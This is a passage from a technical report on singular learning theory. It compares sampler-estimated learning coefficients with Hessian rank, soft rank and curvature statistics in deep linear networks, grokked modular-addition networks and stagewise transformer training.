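| Loss | Minimum | d | Rank | Range for λ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | origin | 3 | 2 | 1 to 1.25 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | origin | 3 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | origin | 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w₁²w₂² | origin | 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
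| w₁²w₂⁴ | origin | 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

Half the Hessian rank at a single minimum can exceed λ, so Bushnaq's lower bound uses the smallest rank among all the minima in the neighbourhood. For example, the Hessian of w₁²w₂⁴ has rank 1 at (0, ½), but λ is less than ½ if the neighbourhood includes the origin. The upper bound holds with the rank at any minimum in the neighbourhood.

The range is narrow only if few directions are flat. If a million-parameter network has 100,000 curved directions, λ lies between 50,000 and 275,000. Rank is also weak evidence about which of two checkpoints has the larger λ. If two checkpoints of a network with d parameters have ranks r₁ < r₂, their ranges for λ are separate only when r₂ exceeds (r₁ + d)/2. If r₁ is 10% of d, r₂ would have to be more than 55% of d. When the gap is smaller, the checkpoint with the higher rank may still have the larger λ, but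 the bounds don't guarantee it.

### The effect of a cutoff

The bounds assume the exact rank at an exact minimum, but at a trained checkpoint we can usually only count the eigenvalues above a cutoff. In practice, Bushnaq advises treating an eigenvalue as zero if it is too small to matter at the chosen noise scale.

Counting the rank too low or too high can invalidate a bound. The one-parameter loss 10⁻⁶w² has λ = ½, but a cutoff of 10⁻³ on Hessian eigenvalues gives it rank 0 and an upper bound of ¼. Measuring the curvature of w⁴ slightly away from its minimum can give rank 1 and a lower bound of ½, although λ is ¼. A thresholded rank no longer bounds λ, though it may still be a useful statistic.

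Computing the rank can also take a lot of computation and memory. The Lanczos algorithm needs at least one Hessian-vector product for each eigenvalue it finds, and its standard form stores a vector with one entry per parameter at every step. For 100 million parameters in single precision, 1,000 such vectors take up 400 gigabytes, and the rank could be far higher than 1,000. Counting the zero eigenvalues and subtracting that number from the parameter count d may not be easier, because an overparameterized network tends to have many of those too.

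### Rank in deep linear networks

Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives the exact learning coefficient of deep linear networks, so we can use them to test whether counting directions works. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists the values for five small networks whose task is to output zero for every input. A minimum is then any choice of weight matrices whose product is zero.

The smallest of them has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with 8 parameters in two 2 × 2 matrices, W₁ and W₂. When all the weights are zero, the loss rises as a fourth power, the Hessian is zero, and the rank bounds only place λ between 0 and 2, while its exact value is 3/2.

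The rank gives a better estimate of λ at most of the nearby minima. When W₁ and W₂ each have matrix rank one and their product is zero, small changes dW₁ and dW₂ alter the product by dW₂W₁ + W₂dW₁. Each term covers a two-dimensional set of matrices, and the two sets share one dimension. The product can therefore change in three independent ways, so the Hessian has rank 3, and half of that is 3/2. The same calculation gives the exact λ for all five networks.

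| Layer widths | Parameters | Exact λ | Range from the rank at the origin | Half the rank at the most degenerate smooth minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 3/2 | 0 to 2 | 3/2 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 12 | 5/2 | 0 to 3 | 5/2 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 16 | 7/2 | 0 to 4 | 7/2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 18 | 7/2 | 0 to 4.5 | 7/2 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 2 |

Two of these networks have 16 parameters. At the origin all 16 directions are flat in both, yet λ is 7/2 for one and 2 for the other, so the number of flat directions there determines neither the value of λ nor which network has the larger one. Lau and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper, from 2023, that such counting fails, and these networks support this for singular points like the origin. Where the minima form a smooth surface and the loss has positive curvature in every direction away from it, λ is exactly half the Hessian rank.

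It therefore matters what kind of point training reaches. Shirodkar trained linear networks with three, four and five layers on targets that needed fewer independent directions than the networks had, until gradient descent had shrunk the unneeded part of the product of the weight matrices to the limit of machine precision. Along that part, the output grew as the displacement raised to the power 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07, respectively. Training had therefore reached a singular point, where the Hessian rank underestimates the learning coefficient.

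A network with one unit per layer and target zero is a simple version of this. Its loss is (w₁w₂…w_L)², and λ is ½ for any number of layers L. With two or more layers, the Hessian rank at the origin is 0. Moving every weight away from the origin by t raises the loss as t^(2L), which alone would suggest a coefficient of 1/(2L). Neither equals λ, because most of the low-loss volume lies along the surfaces where a single weight is zero.

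### Accuracy of λ̂ where the exact value is available

In Lau and colleagues' tests on deep linear networks, λ̂ stayed close to the exact values of λ. They had worried about using the same training data both to find the minimum and to estimate λ there, but saw no adverse effect. However, an error of several per cent would be hard to see on their main plot because its axes are logarithmic.

Shirodkar reports that λ̂ drifts away from the exact coefficient as networks get wider, and so uses λ̂ only for ranking. Some of this drift may reflect the geometry of the minima rather than estimation error. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ of any minimum, and a particular minimum can have a higher λ. In the smallest network above, setting W₂ to zero and choosing an invertible W₁ gives a minimum with rank 4 and λ = 2, so an estimate of 2 there would be correct even though the formula gives 3/2.

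Agreement on linear networks does not guarantee agreement elsewhere. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) notes, citing a 2025 sampling benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland, that SGLD estimation is not theoretically guaranteed to converge. Without a known λ, it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged, and tuning its settings takes considerable effort.

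They contribute an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss in two parameters, using a diagram called the Newton polygon. This is the smallest convex region that contains, for every term w₁ᵃw₂ᵇ in the loss, the point (a, b) and everything above and to the right of it. In suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal enters the region. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the edge from (2, 0) to (0, 4) crosses the diagonal at δ = 4/3, which gives λ = ¾, the sum of ½ and ¼.

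The diagram can give the wrong λ if the coordinates are poorly chosen. For example, expanding (w₁ − w₂)² gives terms at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so δ = 1 and the diagram suggests λ = 1. Substituting u = w₁ − w₂ turns the loss into u², which gives δ = 2 and the correct value, λ = ½. Earlier methods search for such a change of variables but may never finish. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify the cases where that happens and handle them separately, so their algorithm always stops. They apply it to polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and find examples in which λ falls as layers are added. Two parameters are far too few for a real network, but comparing a sampler's estimates with the exact values can show that the sampler is badly tuned.

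### Reading the order of each flat direction

Hessian rank counts every direction without curvature as zero. Shirodkar calls these dead directions and tries to distinguish between them by measuring how slowly the loss rises along each one.

If the network's output changes as tᵏ when the weights move a distance t along some direction, the loss rises as t²ᵏ, and that direction alone has a learning coefficient of 1/(2k). An ordinary curved direction has order k = 1 and coefficient ½. To find k, Shirodkar measures the curvature of the network's predictions, taken from the Fisher information matrix, at 16 distances from the checkpoint. This curvature grows as t^(2(k−1)), so its slope on a log-log plot is 2(k − 1). An automatic search picks the stretch that best fits a straight line.

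The theory predicts k for a hidden unit that training has switched off, meaning that all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. Increasing both sets of weights in proportion to t makes a ReLU unit's activation proportional to t and its effect on the output proportional to t². That gives k = 2 and a coefficient of 1/4, the largest value the upper bound allows for a flat direction. With a squared ReLU, the activation grows as t², so k = 3 and the coefficient is 1/6. Increasing only the incoming weights doesn't change the output, so that direction contributes nothing.

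The measurements match these predictions closely. When Shirodkar switched units off by hand, the measured k was 2, 3 and 4 for three activation functions. In transformers that had grokked modular addition, the fits gave 2.99 for squared ReLU and 1.99 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which the prediction is also 2. A vision transformer trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes gave 3.00 and about 2.0 for the same two activations. The search for the best-fitting part of the plot did not use the predicted orders, which makes the agreement more convincing.

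A randomly chosen direction would almost certainly look like an ordinary curved one, so the method finds candidate directions from the covariance of each layer's inputs and the covariance of the gradients at its outputs. These are the two ingredients of a curvature approximation called K-FAC. A symmetry of the network can also look like k = 2 if moving the weights in a straight line departs slightly from the curved path that leaves the output unchanged. Shirodkar distinguishes such cases by how small the curvature is. For one attention symmetry in a vision transformer, it was a million times smaller than along an active direction.

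Some networks have no clean order to measure. Shirodkar trained transformers on modular addition with Muon, a recent optimizer, and scanned eight candidate directions in one block for each of three random seeds. None of the 24 directions gave a clean order, but 23 of the 24 did when he changed how Muon orthogonalizes its updates. In one run of a related optimizer, the number of dead directions in a block rose from 188 to 562 around the time of grokking, while k stayed near 3.

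λ depends on how the directions combine as well as on the k of each one. The coefficients of independent directions add, so w₁⁴ + w₂⁶ has λ = 1/4 + 1/6. In a product such as w₁⁴w₂⁶, λ is the smallest coefficient, 1/6. So 562 directions of order 3 would contribute about 94 to λ if they were all independent, but only 1/6 if they were all factors of one product.

Shirodkar's program works out which rule applies and recovers the exact λ in twelve simple cases. It fails on the five matrix networks in the table above, returning half the parameter count (4, 6, 8 and 9) for the two-layer networks and ½ for the three-layer one. It gives the correct values only after it recognizes the type of network and uses Aoyagi's formula. Shirodkar still recommends the sampler for getting a single number that describes a large network.

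### Sampler estimates on a grokked network

Shirodkar also ran the sampler on a squared-ReLU transformer that had grokked modular addition. For the whole model, λ̂ was 116.7 ± 2.2. When the sampler varied only the weights of one MLP block (the layers between attention layers), λ̂ was 147 ± 2. For a single dead unit, the estimate was negative at every setting tried. The order-3 direction in that unit should contribute 1/6, which is less than a tenth of the uncertainty on the whole-model estimate.

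The block's λ̂ is higher than the full model's, and Shirodkar doesn't explain why. This couldn't happen in a quadratic basin if both chains had converged and used the same γ and nβ. Freezing the other weights leaves a smaller Hessian whose kth-largest eigenvalue never exceeds the full Hessian's kth-largest, so the soft rank can't rise. Different sampler settings could explain the higher value. So could a nonzero gradient at the checkpoint, because a chain that can move every weight has more ways to reach a lower loss, which reduces λ̂.

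The true λ can behave this way too. At the origin, (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² − w₄²)² has λ = ½. Freezing w₄ at zero gives (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)² and raises λ to ¾, because the loss then has a single minimum instead of a whole surface of them. The published numbers don't distinguish between these explanations, so it is unsafe to treat block estimates as shares of the total.

Sampler settings did not carry over between networks. On a GELU network, settings fixed in advance gave λ̂ = 157 ± 57, with a convergence statistic of 1.30. This statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. For the squared-ReLU network, tuning the sampler over a grid of 25 settings and computing the final estimate took 453 seconds in total, compared with 18 seconds to read the order of one direction.

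In a set of 18 checkpoints from modular-addition networks, seven gave a negative λ̂ or chains that disagreed, even after separate tuning for each. For all 18, Shirodkar computed a substitute that takes little compute: half the number of hidden units, minus a little for each dead one. Over the seven distinct models for which the sampler worked, this count ranged from 7,952 to 8,186, while λ̂ ranged from 42 to 151. The two rankings agreed moderately (rank correlation 0.71), mostly because both separated one family of optimizers from another. Within a single run, the count and λ̂ moved in opposite directions.

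The size of these networks is unclear. The setup lists a model width of 8, with four times as many hidden units per block, but the dead-unit count starts from 16,384 hidden units. Eight layers of 2,048 hidden units would give that total, so the 8 is probably the depth.

A soft rank came closer to the sampler's estimates. Shirodkar trained one-block transformers of width 128 with seven optimizer setups and estimated λ̂ separately for the MLP and attention blocks. He also computed half the soft rank of each block from its K-FAC approximation, which takes one forward and one backward pass. The table gives medians over three seeds. The "gauge" optimizers take the network's symmetries into account.

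| Optimizer | MLP half soft rank | MLP λ̂ | Attention half soft rank | Attention λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 65 | 756 | 191 | 624 |
| Muon | 9 | 17 | 22 | 175 |
| Muon with weight decay | 6 | 27 | 14 | 146 |
| AdamW | 20 | 23 | 140 | 352 |
| AdamW, matched settings | 12 | 55 | 198 | 634 |
| Gauge Muon | 49 | 66 | 122 | 207 |
| Gauge Adam | 0.0 | 0.4 | 258 | 230 |

The rank correlation between λ̂ and half the soft rank was 0.82 for the MLP blocks and 0.79 for attention. The correlation with an unweighted rank was only 0.29. The SGD network shows why, since its MLP inputs had low rank but its MLP block had by far the highest λ̂.

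There are only seven points, and the correlation for the MLP blocks depends heavily on the two extremes, SGD and gauge Adam. Without them, it is 0.5. The two values also differ by a factor of 12 for SGD's MLP block, though they nearly agree for AdamW's. λ̂ is larger in 13 of the 14 comparisons. A rank cutoff that is too high would have this effect. Shirodkar set it to 0.1, close to the sampler's γ, but in a quadratic basin the matching cutoff is γ/(nβ), which is much smaller when nβ is large. Repeating the comparison with that cutoff would show how much of the gap remains.

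### Noise from small batches

λ̂ depends on small differences in loss, which the sampler usually measures on small batches of data. The average over many fresh batches is still unbiased, so batch noise makes λ̂ less precise without shifting it systematically. The danger lies in the baseline that one subtracts. Cai shows this on the loss w² with artificial noise. With the true minimum as the baseline, the estimate was 0.53. With the lowest noisy loss along the chain instead, it was 11.0, because the lowest of many noisy readings is usually an unlucky one, and nβ = 10,000 multiplies the error.

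In Cai's MNIST classifiers, whether the learning-coefficient estimate rose or fell between epochs 40 and 100 depended on the baseline loss. The estimate rose from 253 to 373 when the baseline was the loss at each checkpoint. It fell from 117 to 91 when the baseline was the lowest loss on each checkpoint's sampling chain, and from 503 to 91 when the baseline was the lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain.

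Cai's variance-based alternative avoids the baseline, but batch noise biases it by adding to the variance of the measured losses. On w², averaging 64 noisy readings at each point still left an excess of 6.25, giving an estimate of 6.83 when it should have been 0.55. Cai corrects this by evaluating several independent batches at the same parameters. Their losses differ only because of noise, so one can estimate the noise variance and subtract it. This reduced the estimate to 0.58.

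In the MNIST networks, the correction removed 55% of the raw variance at epoch 1, 78% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, by 242 on average, while the corrected estimate rose in all five, by 48 on average. The corrected estimate also rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and neighbourhood radius. Without the correction, the networks would have appeared to be still becoming simpler by this measure. Cai doesn't interpret the rise as a change in λ, partly because it did not persist after an adjustment for linear effects.

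The correction requires several extra loss evaluations at every sampled point used in the estimate. It removes noise from the loss measurements but does not change the chain's path, so errors from large steps and noisy gradients remain.

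## An in-context regression transformer: which measure marks the stages of training

An estimate can mark the stages of training without being accurate at any single checkpoint, as long as its curve turns or levels off when the network changes. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the transformer study introduced earlier, compares λ̂ with the Hessian trace and top eigenvalue as markers of these stages in a transformer with 51,717 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that λ̂ divides training into clear stages and that the Hessian statistics don't.

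### From a λ̂ curve to stage boundaries

The network learns to do linear regression from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Each prompt has its own rule, a vector t of four numbers drawn at random, so the network can't store the rule in its weights and has to work it out from the prompt. The prompt lists eight inputs x, also random vectors of four numbers, each followed by an output y equal to t·x plus noise of variance 0.125. The network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Training took 500,000 steps of 256 new prompts each, with no weight decay.

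Hoogland and colleagues saved 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly and 90 spaced logarithmically. At each one they ran ten SGLD chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each chain. They reused the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve of estimates.

The stage boundaries come from a smooth curve (a Gaussian process) fitted to λ̂. A checkpoint is a boundary if the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step is zero there. If λ̂ levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it, so a point where the curve is locally flattest also counts if its slope is within a chosen tolerance of zero. The slope in log steps is the step number times the ordinary slope, so both are zero at the same places, but the choice between them affects which near-plateaus pass the tolerance.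 The spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing also affect the boundaries. Once these choices are fixed, a program can place the boundaries without further judgement.

The procedure gave four boundaries and five stages, which the study labels LR1 to LR5, for linear regression.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in λ̂ | What changes in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learns to predict zero whatever the prompt |
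| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learns to use the examples in the prompt |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights near the output shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

About 94% of the fall in loss comes before step 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps the loss barely changes while λ̂ drops by a third of its earlier rise, so a second measure is most useful in this period.

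Some boundaries are sharper than others. λ̂ has a maximum at step 40,000 and a minimum at 320,000, but it only levels off at 1,000 and 126,000, so those two boundaries depend more on the smoothing and the tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimates with different sampler seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is larger than the rise of 3.56 in LR5. Differences along one curve are more reliable than this figure suggests because the checkpoints share the same noise, but the last boundary is still better read as the end of a fall than as the start of a rise. All five training runs with different seeds showed the same five stages, with little variation between runs.

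### Changes measured without λ̂

Hoogland and colleagues checked the stages against the network's predictions and weights. A network that ignores the prompt does best by predicting zero, because the random rules average to zero. The mean squared prediction reached its minimum of 0.1 slightly after step 1,000. That is less than the variance of the noise in y, so the network's predictions were close to zero. This is good independent evidence for the first boundary.

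During LR2 the network learned to use the earlier pairs. At first it got better at early positions in the prompt and temporarily worse at later ones. Around step 23,000 the gain from the fourth pair to the eighth stopped growing, while the gain over the first four pairs kept growing until the end of training. In the second half of LR2 the embedding, the linear map that feeds each input into the network, began to lose one of its five independent directions. From about that time, λ̂ rose more slowly.

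The later changes mostly involve layer normalization, which rescales the activations before each block and multiplies every dimension by a learned weight. In LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of the 64 weights in the final normalization went to zero, so the network came to read its answer from only a few dimensions. Performance on typical prompts still improved slightly. Between steps 75,000 and 130,000, performance got worse for inputs drawn with more than about three times the usual variance but kept improving on prompts with an unusually large t. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* calls LR3 and LR4 "collapse" stages and describes them as worsening performance on rare rules of large magnitude, which doesn't match those measurements.

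None of these measurements uses λ̂, but most of the changes are gradual, so they support a rough division into stages better than exact boundaries. The inner normalization weights started to change halfway through LR2 and those near the output towards its end, so neither change began at step 40,000. The main evidence for a separate stage after step 320,000 is that performance on unusual inputs stopped changing. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had used λ̂ to divide the run, and they report no test of how often arbitrary boundaries would also have matched some change.

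λ̂ can also turn without a known cause. In a one-layer language model from the same study, it fell between steps 400 and 900, which added a boundary at step 400. The change in behaviour that they could identify came at step 900, and they did not closely investigate the earlier fall.

### The trace and top eigenvalue over the same run

Hoogland and colleagues used the PyHessian package to estimate the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalue on a batch of 1,024 samples. They did not estimate its rank. According to their description of the training setup, they ran λ̂ estimation and their other analyses on the same 190 checkpoints.

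They describe the trace and the top eigenvalue together as "curvature". Curvature and λ̂ both rose in the first part of LR2. Curvature began to fall at around step 20,000, while λ̂ continued to rise until 40,000. Both fell in the first part of LR3. Curvature began to rise at around 120,000, while λ̂ kept falling for another 200,000 steps. They count one of the four λ̂ boundaries as detected and three as missed. The detected one is presumably the boundary at 126,000, since it is the closest to a turn in the curvature.

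| Boundary | λ̂ | Test loss | Trace and top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Levels off during a rise | Clearly visible | Not detected |
| 40,000 | Maximum | Clearly visible | Not detected, falling since about 20,000 |
| 126,000 | Levels off during a fall | Not clearly visible | Turn upward near 120,000 |
| 320,000 | Minimum | Not clearly visible | Not detected |

Hoogland and colleagues note that the first two boundaries are clearly visible in the loss. If curvature shows the boundary at 126,000, then the loss and the Hessian together identify three of the four. Only the one at 320,000 requires λ̂ to detect, and the researchers found no significant change in the network after it. Curvature is arguably the clearer signal at 126,000, because it reverses direction there while λ̂ only levels off.

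The curvature peak near step 20,000 is an error only if the λ̂ boundaries are correct. At about 23,000 steps, the benefit from later examples stopped growing and the network stopped recovering on moderately large inputs. The embedding also began to collapse in that half of the stage. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that performance on extreme inputs may reveal additional substages in LR2 and LR3. The peak could therefore reflect a real change that appears in λ̂ only as a slower rise, though a rough coincidence in one run is weak evidence for that.

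The checkpoints are frequent enough to separate the two peaks. The evenly spaced ones are 5,000 steps apart, so the peaks at steps 20,000 and 40,000 are at least four checkpoints apart. The difference between steps 120,000 and 126,000 is about one checkpoint interval.

### How fair the comparison was

Hoogland and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the loss, λ̂ and the weight norm and computed their slopes, but they describe no such fit for the Hessian trace or top eigenvalue. Under the rule used for λ̂, the turning points in the Hessian curves near steps 20,000 and 120,000 would each have been a stage boundary, and smoothing might have revealed plateaus elsewhere. Only one of those two boundaries would be close to a λ̂ boundary, so the measures would still disagree, but that is different from finding no clear boundaries in the Hessian curves.

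The paper reports the spread of λ̂ between chains and between repeated estimates, but gives no such error for the Hessian statistics. Hutchinson's estimator has random error from its test vectors, and using a batch of 1,024 samples adds sampling error, which would be partly shared between checkpoints if the batch stayed the same. A broad rise and fall over tens of thousands of steps is unlikely to be noise, but noise could hide a short plateau, and two of the λ̂ boundaries are plateaus.

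λ̂ showed the five stages in five runs, but the Hessian comparison covers only one of them. Repeating the comparison on the other four would show whether the curvature peak precedes the λ̂ peak in all five runs.

The learning-rate schedule could be a common cause of the changes in λ̂ and curvature. The learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell. The study reports no turn in λ̂ or curvature at that step, so the stage boundaries don't simply reflect the peak in the schedule. The rising rate could still have affected curvature earlier in the run, and the study includes no constant-rate run for comparison.

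### Why λ̂ does not copy the trace here

In a quadratic basin, λ̂ becomes proportional to the trace if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong or the chains are short. Neither condition seems to explain the results in this network. The calculations below are original to this report and use the settings that Hoogland and colleagues published.

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of sampler settings. In the captions of its calibration plots, each sampler step multiplies both the loss gradient and the distance from the checkpoint by 0.01. Along a direction with curvature h, the gradient is h times the displacement, so the loss gradient and the pull toward the checkpoint have equal strength at h = 1, which is the cutoff. The table of default settings lists nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, which puts the cutoff at γ/nβ = 0.2. If the sampler follows the printed update rule, which halves the pull, the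 cutoff is 0.1.

Under either set, the chains are long enough for the pull to set the cutoff, unlike those in the later regression study discussed above. With the first set, the variance in even the flattest direction has effectively reached its final value by the end of the burn-in. With the weakest pull, that variance has reached 86% of its final value by then, and its average over the retained steps is within 2% of the final value.

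Since λ̂ barely responds when a direction far above the cutoff gets steeper, it can fall while the trace rises. Suppose the cutoff is 1 and one checkpoint has one direction with curvature 100 and 40 directions with curvature 5. Its trace is 300 and λ̂ is 17.2. A later checkpoint has one direction with curvature 250 and 20 directions with curvature 5. The trace rises to 350 and the top eigenvalue more than doubles, but λ̂ falls to 8.8. The pattern reported for the steps after 120,000 can therefore occur in a perfectly quadratic basin.

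Hoogland and colleagues similarly attribute the disagreement to the largest eigenvalues, which they say dominate the Hessian statistics, so these statistics don't capture the finer degeneracy that dominates λ̂. The calculation supports their claim that the largest eigenvalues dominate these statistics. It also shows that second derivatives alone could produce the disagreement, without quartic directions, because half the soft rank could disagree with the trace in the same way. Their experiment shows that λ̂ carries information missing from the trace and top eigenvalue, but that information could still be present in the full Hessian.

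The network is small enough that a direct test would have been practical. Computing the full Hessian takes 51,717 Hessian-vector products, about as many as the 50,000 gradient steps used for each λ̂ estimate, and the matrix fits in 10.7 gigabytes in single precision. Its eigenvalues would give the soft rank at the sampler's cutoff. If half the soft rank had the same plateaus as λ̂, second derivatives would be enough to mark the stages. A mismatch would suggest higher-order terms or errors from sampling away from a minimum.

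### Whether the fall in λ̂ means a lower λ

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse of the normalization weights explains part of the late fall in λ̂, because parameters that follow a zero weight stop affecting the output. Their rule for two linear maps in sequence is that if the first loses one independent direction and the second has D outputs, then D weights in the second become irrelevant and λ falls by D/2.

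The first attention layer has 12,288 weights that read from the embedding's 64 dimensions, or 192 per dimension. By the rule, λ would have fallen by 96 if the embedding had lost one direction completely and all 192 weights had counted in full. The total observed fall in LR3 and LR4 was 56.4. But the embedding never lost the direction completely, since it still carried 2.9% of the variance in the output, and a normalization step sits between the embedding and the attention layer. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treat the argument as intuition and don't claim that it accounts for the measured fall.

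Near the output, the network multiplies each dimension by a normalization weight w₁ and then by a readout weight w₂. A simplified loss for one dimension is (w₁w₂ − u)², where u is the target value of their product. If u is 1, the true λ is ½ everywhere on the curve of solutions. If u is 0 and both weights have collapsed to zero, the loss is w₁²w₂² and the true λ is still ½.

The estimate λ̂ falls when the dimension collapses. With nβ and γ both equal to 66.7, which corresponds to a cutoff of 1, the quadratic formula gives a λ̂ of 0.4 at (1, 1) when u is 1. For the collapsed dimension, expanding the sampler's average at the origin gives about 0.013. The Hessian trace also drops from 4 to 0, and its rank from 1 to 0. So a fall in λ̂ at these settings may show that the sampler can no longer resolve some directions, even if they contribute as much to the exact coefficient as before. λ̂ would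 still be a useful signal of collapse, but so would a Hessian rank with a suitable cutoff.

The real network has many interacting dimensions, and its true λ may well have fallen. Estimates at several larger values of nβ, with γ held fixed, could help tell the two cases apart. As nβ increased, the contribution of the collapsed dimension above would slowly rise back towards ½, while that of an unused parameter would stay at zero.

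### Language models with both measures

The study's other main network, a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, has no Hessian comparison. Its λ̂ curve also divides training into five stages, LM1 to LM5. In LM1, up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and λ̂ rose by 26.4. In LM2, up to step 6,500, it learned common longer sequences, and λ̂ rose by 22.5. In LM3 and LM4, up to step 17,000, it developed attention heads (units that move information between positions) that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. λ̂ fell by 1.57 in LM3 and rose by 8.62 in LM4. The sampler's cutoff for this model was 4.6, or 2.3 with the halved pull, so the regression network's result may not apply to it.

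*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) plots the Hessian trace over training for this kind of language model. The trace shows some of the stage transitions, and its curves resemble the λ̂ curves in some respects but not others. This result is less unfavorable to the Hessian than the one from the regression network.

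Wang and colleagues estimated a λ̂ curve for each attention head by freezing all the other weights and letting the sampler vary only that head's. They then grouped the heads by the shape of these curves over training, using a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the types of head they had identified separately, using attention patterns and the effect of disabling each head. In the second layer, heads with a higher λ̂ also tended to have memorized more token sequences. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, so the shape of the curve matters more here than its value at any checkpoint.

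λ̂ also depends on the data used to measure the loss. At the end of training, two heads that copy repeated patterns had nearly identical λ̂ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher λ̂ on computer code. Disabling that head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and other code-like structure, which confirmed the difference without using λ̂.

Estimates for individual heads may also help to explain the small dip in the third stage, which Hoogland and colleagues suggested might come from interaction between heads. Wang and colleagues measured λ̂ on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler sequences. During the third stage, the estimates began to fall for some first-layer heads and to rise for second-layer heads. The λ̂ or trace of a whole network can stay almost constant while the values for its parts change in opposite directions.

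This refinement also works for the Hessian. One can restrict the Hessian to one head's weights by taking the corresponding block of the matrix, and compute it on any data. Ji and colleagues' results for the bracket-matching components of Pythia-1B suggest that which measure does better depends on whether a stage adds new constrained directions or increases the curvature along existing ones.

In all these transformers, researchers had to decide what counted as a stage. In grokking, the delayed rise in test accuracy marks a boundary that doesn't depend on λ̂ or the Hessian trace, and Cullen and colleagues track both measures across it.

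## Grokking in modular addition: agreement, then divergence

A network groks when it fits its training data early but only learns to get new data right much later, often after thousands more epochs (passes through the training data). Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this for small arithmetic tasks. The standard one is modular addition, in which numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock. With p = 53, for example, 30 + 40 gives 17.

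Cullen and colleagues used p = 53, which gives 2,809 ordered pairs (a, b). They trained on 40% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. The network receives each pair as 106 numbers, all 0 except for two 1s that mark a and b. Each of its 1,024 hidden units adds a learned weight for a to a learned weight for b and squares the sum. The 53 outputs, one per possible answer, are weighted sums of these squares. Squaring is enough for modular addition because it multiplies the two weights together, and products of sines and cosines of a and b can be combined into sines and cosines of a + b. The loss is half the squared error, computed after subtracting each output's average error over the examples so that fitting a constant doesn't lower it.

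### The predicted λ

Cullen and colleagues derive λ for this network by counting directions. A hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by a number α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² leaves every output unchanged, so one of the unit's 3p directions is degenerate. If the K hidden units are otherwise unrelated, each remaining direction changes the function in its own way and adds ½, so

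λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024 this is 80,896, only 512 less than half the number of weights. Cullen and colleagues call it a generic reference value, because a trained network may have more structure than the count reflects. If the network effectively uses fewer distinct hidden units, their number replaces K.

They tested the formula on networks with several widths and values of p, and the final λ̂ grew linearly with both. They don't claim that the absolute values match the formula, since they interpret λ̂ only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. The linear trend only weakly supports this formula because the number of weights, 3pK, also grows linearly with both.

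The formula also doesn't account for the limit set by the size of the training set, which has about 1,120 pairs with 53 outputs each, or about 59,500 numbers to fit. The Hessian rank at a zero-loss minimum can't exceed that number, so wherever the minima form a smooth surface, λ for the training loss is at most half that number, just under 30,000. The formula passes this limit at a width of about 380. Even the full table of 2,809 pairs would raise the limit only to about 74,400, still below the formula's 80,896. The formula assumes inputs varied enough to reveal every change in the hidden units' combined quadratic functions, but pairs of ones reveal only some of these changes. If λ̂ keeps growing in proportion to width beyond 380, the cause must be something other than the count in the formula, whereas an estimate that behaves like the Hessian trace has no such limit.

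The theory doesn't yet establish that the memorizing solution has the higher λ either. Early in training the output weights learn quickly while the incoming weights barely move. With the incoming weights frozen, Cullen and colleagues place λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, which here means between 2,783 and 27,136. Both values are far below the generalizing network's 80,896. By the formula, that network would have to use fewer than 344 distinct hidden units to get below 27,136. But the lower values leave out every direction that involves the incoming weights, so the comparison doesn't show that λ rises when the network generalizes. The claim that grokking leads to a basin with lower λ therefore rests on the measured curves.

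### Both measures across the transition

For the main comparison, Cullen and colleagues trained the network from 100 random seeds. They estimated λ̂ from the training data alone, estimated the Hessian trace, and averaged the curves over seeds.

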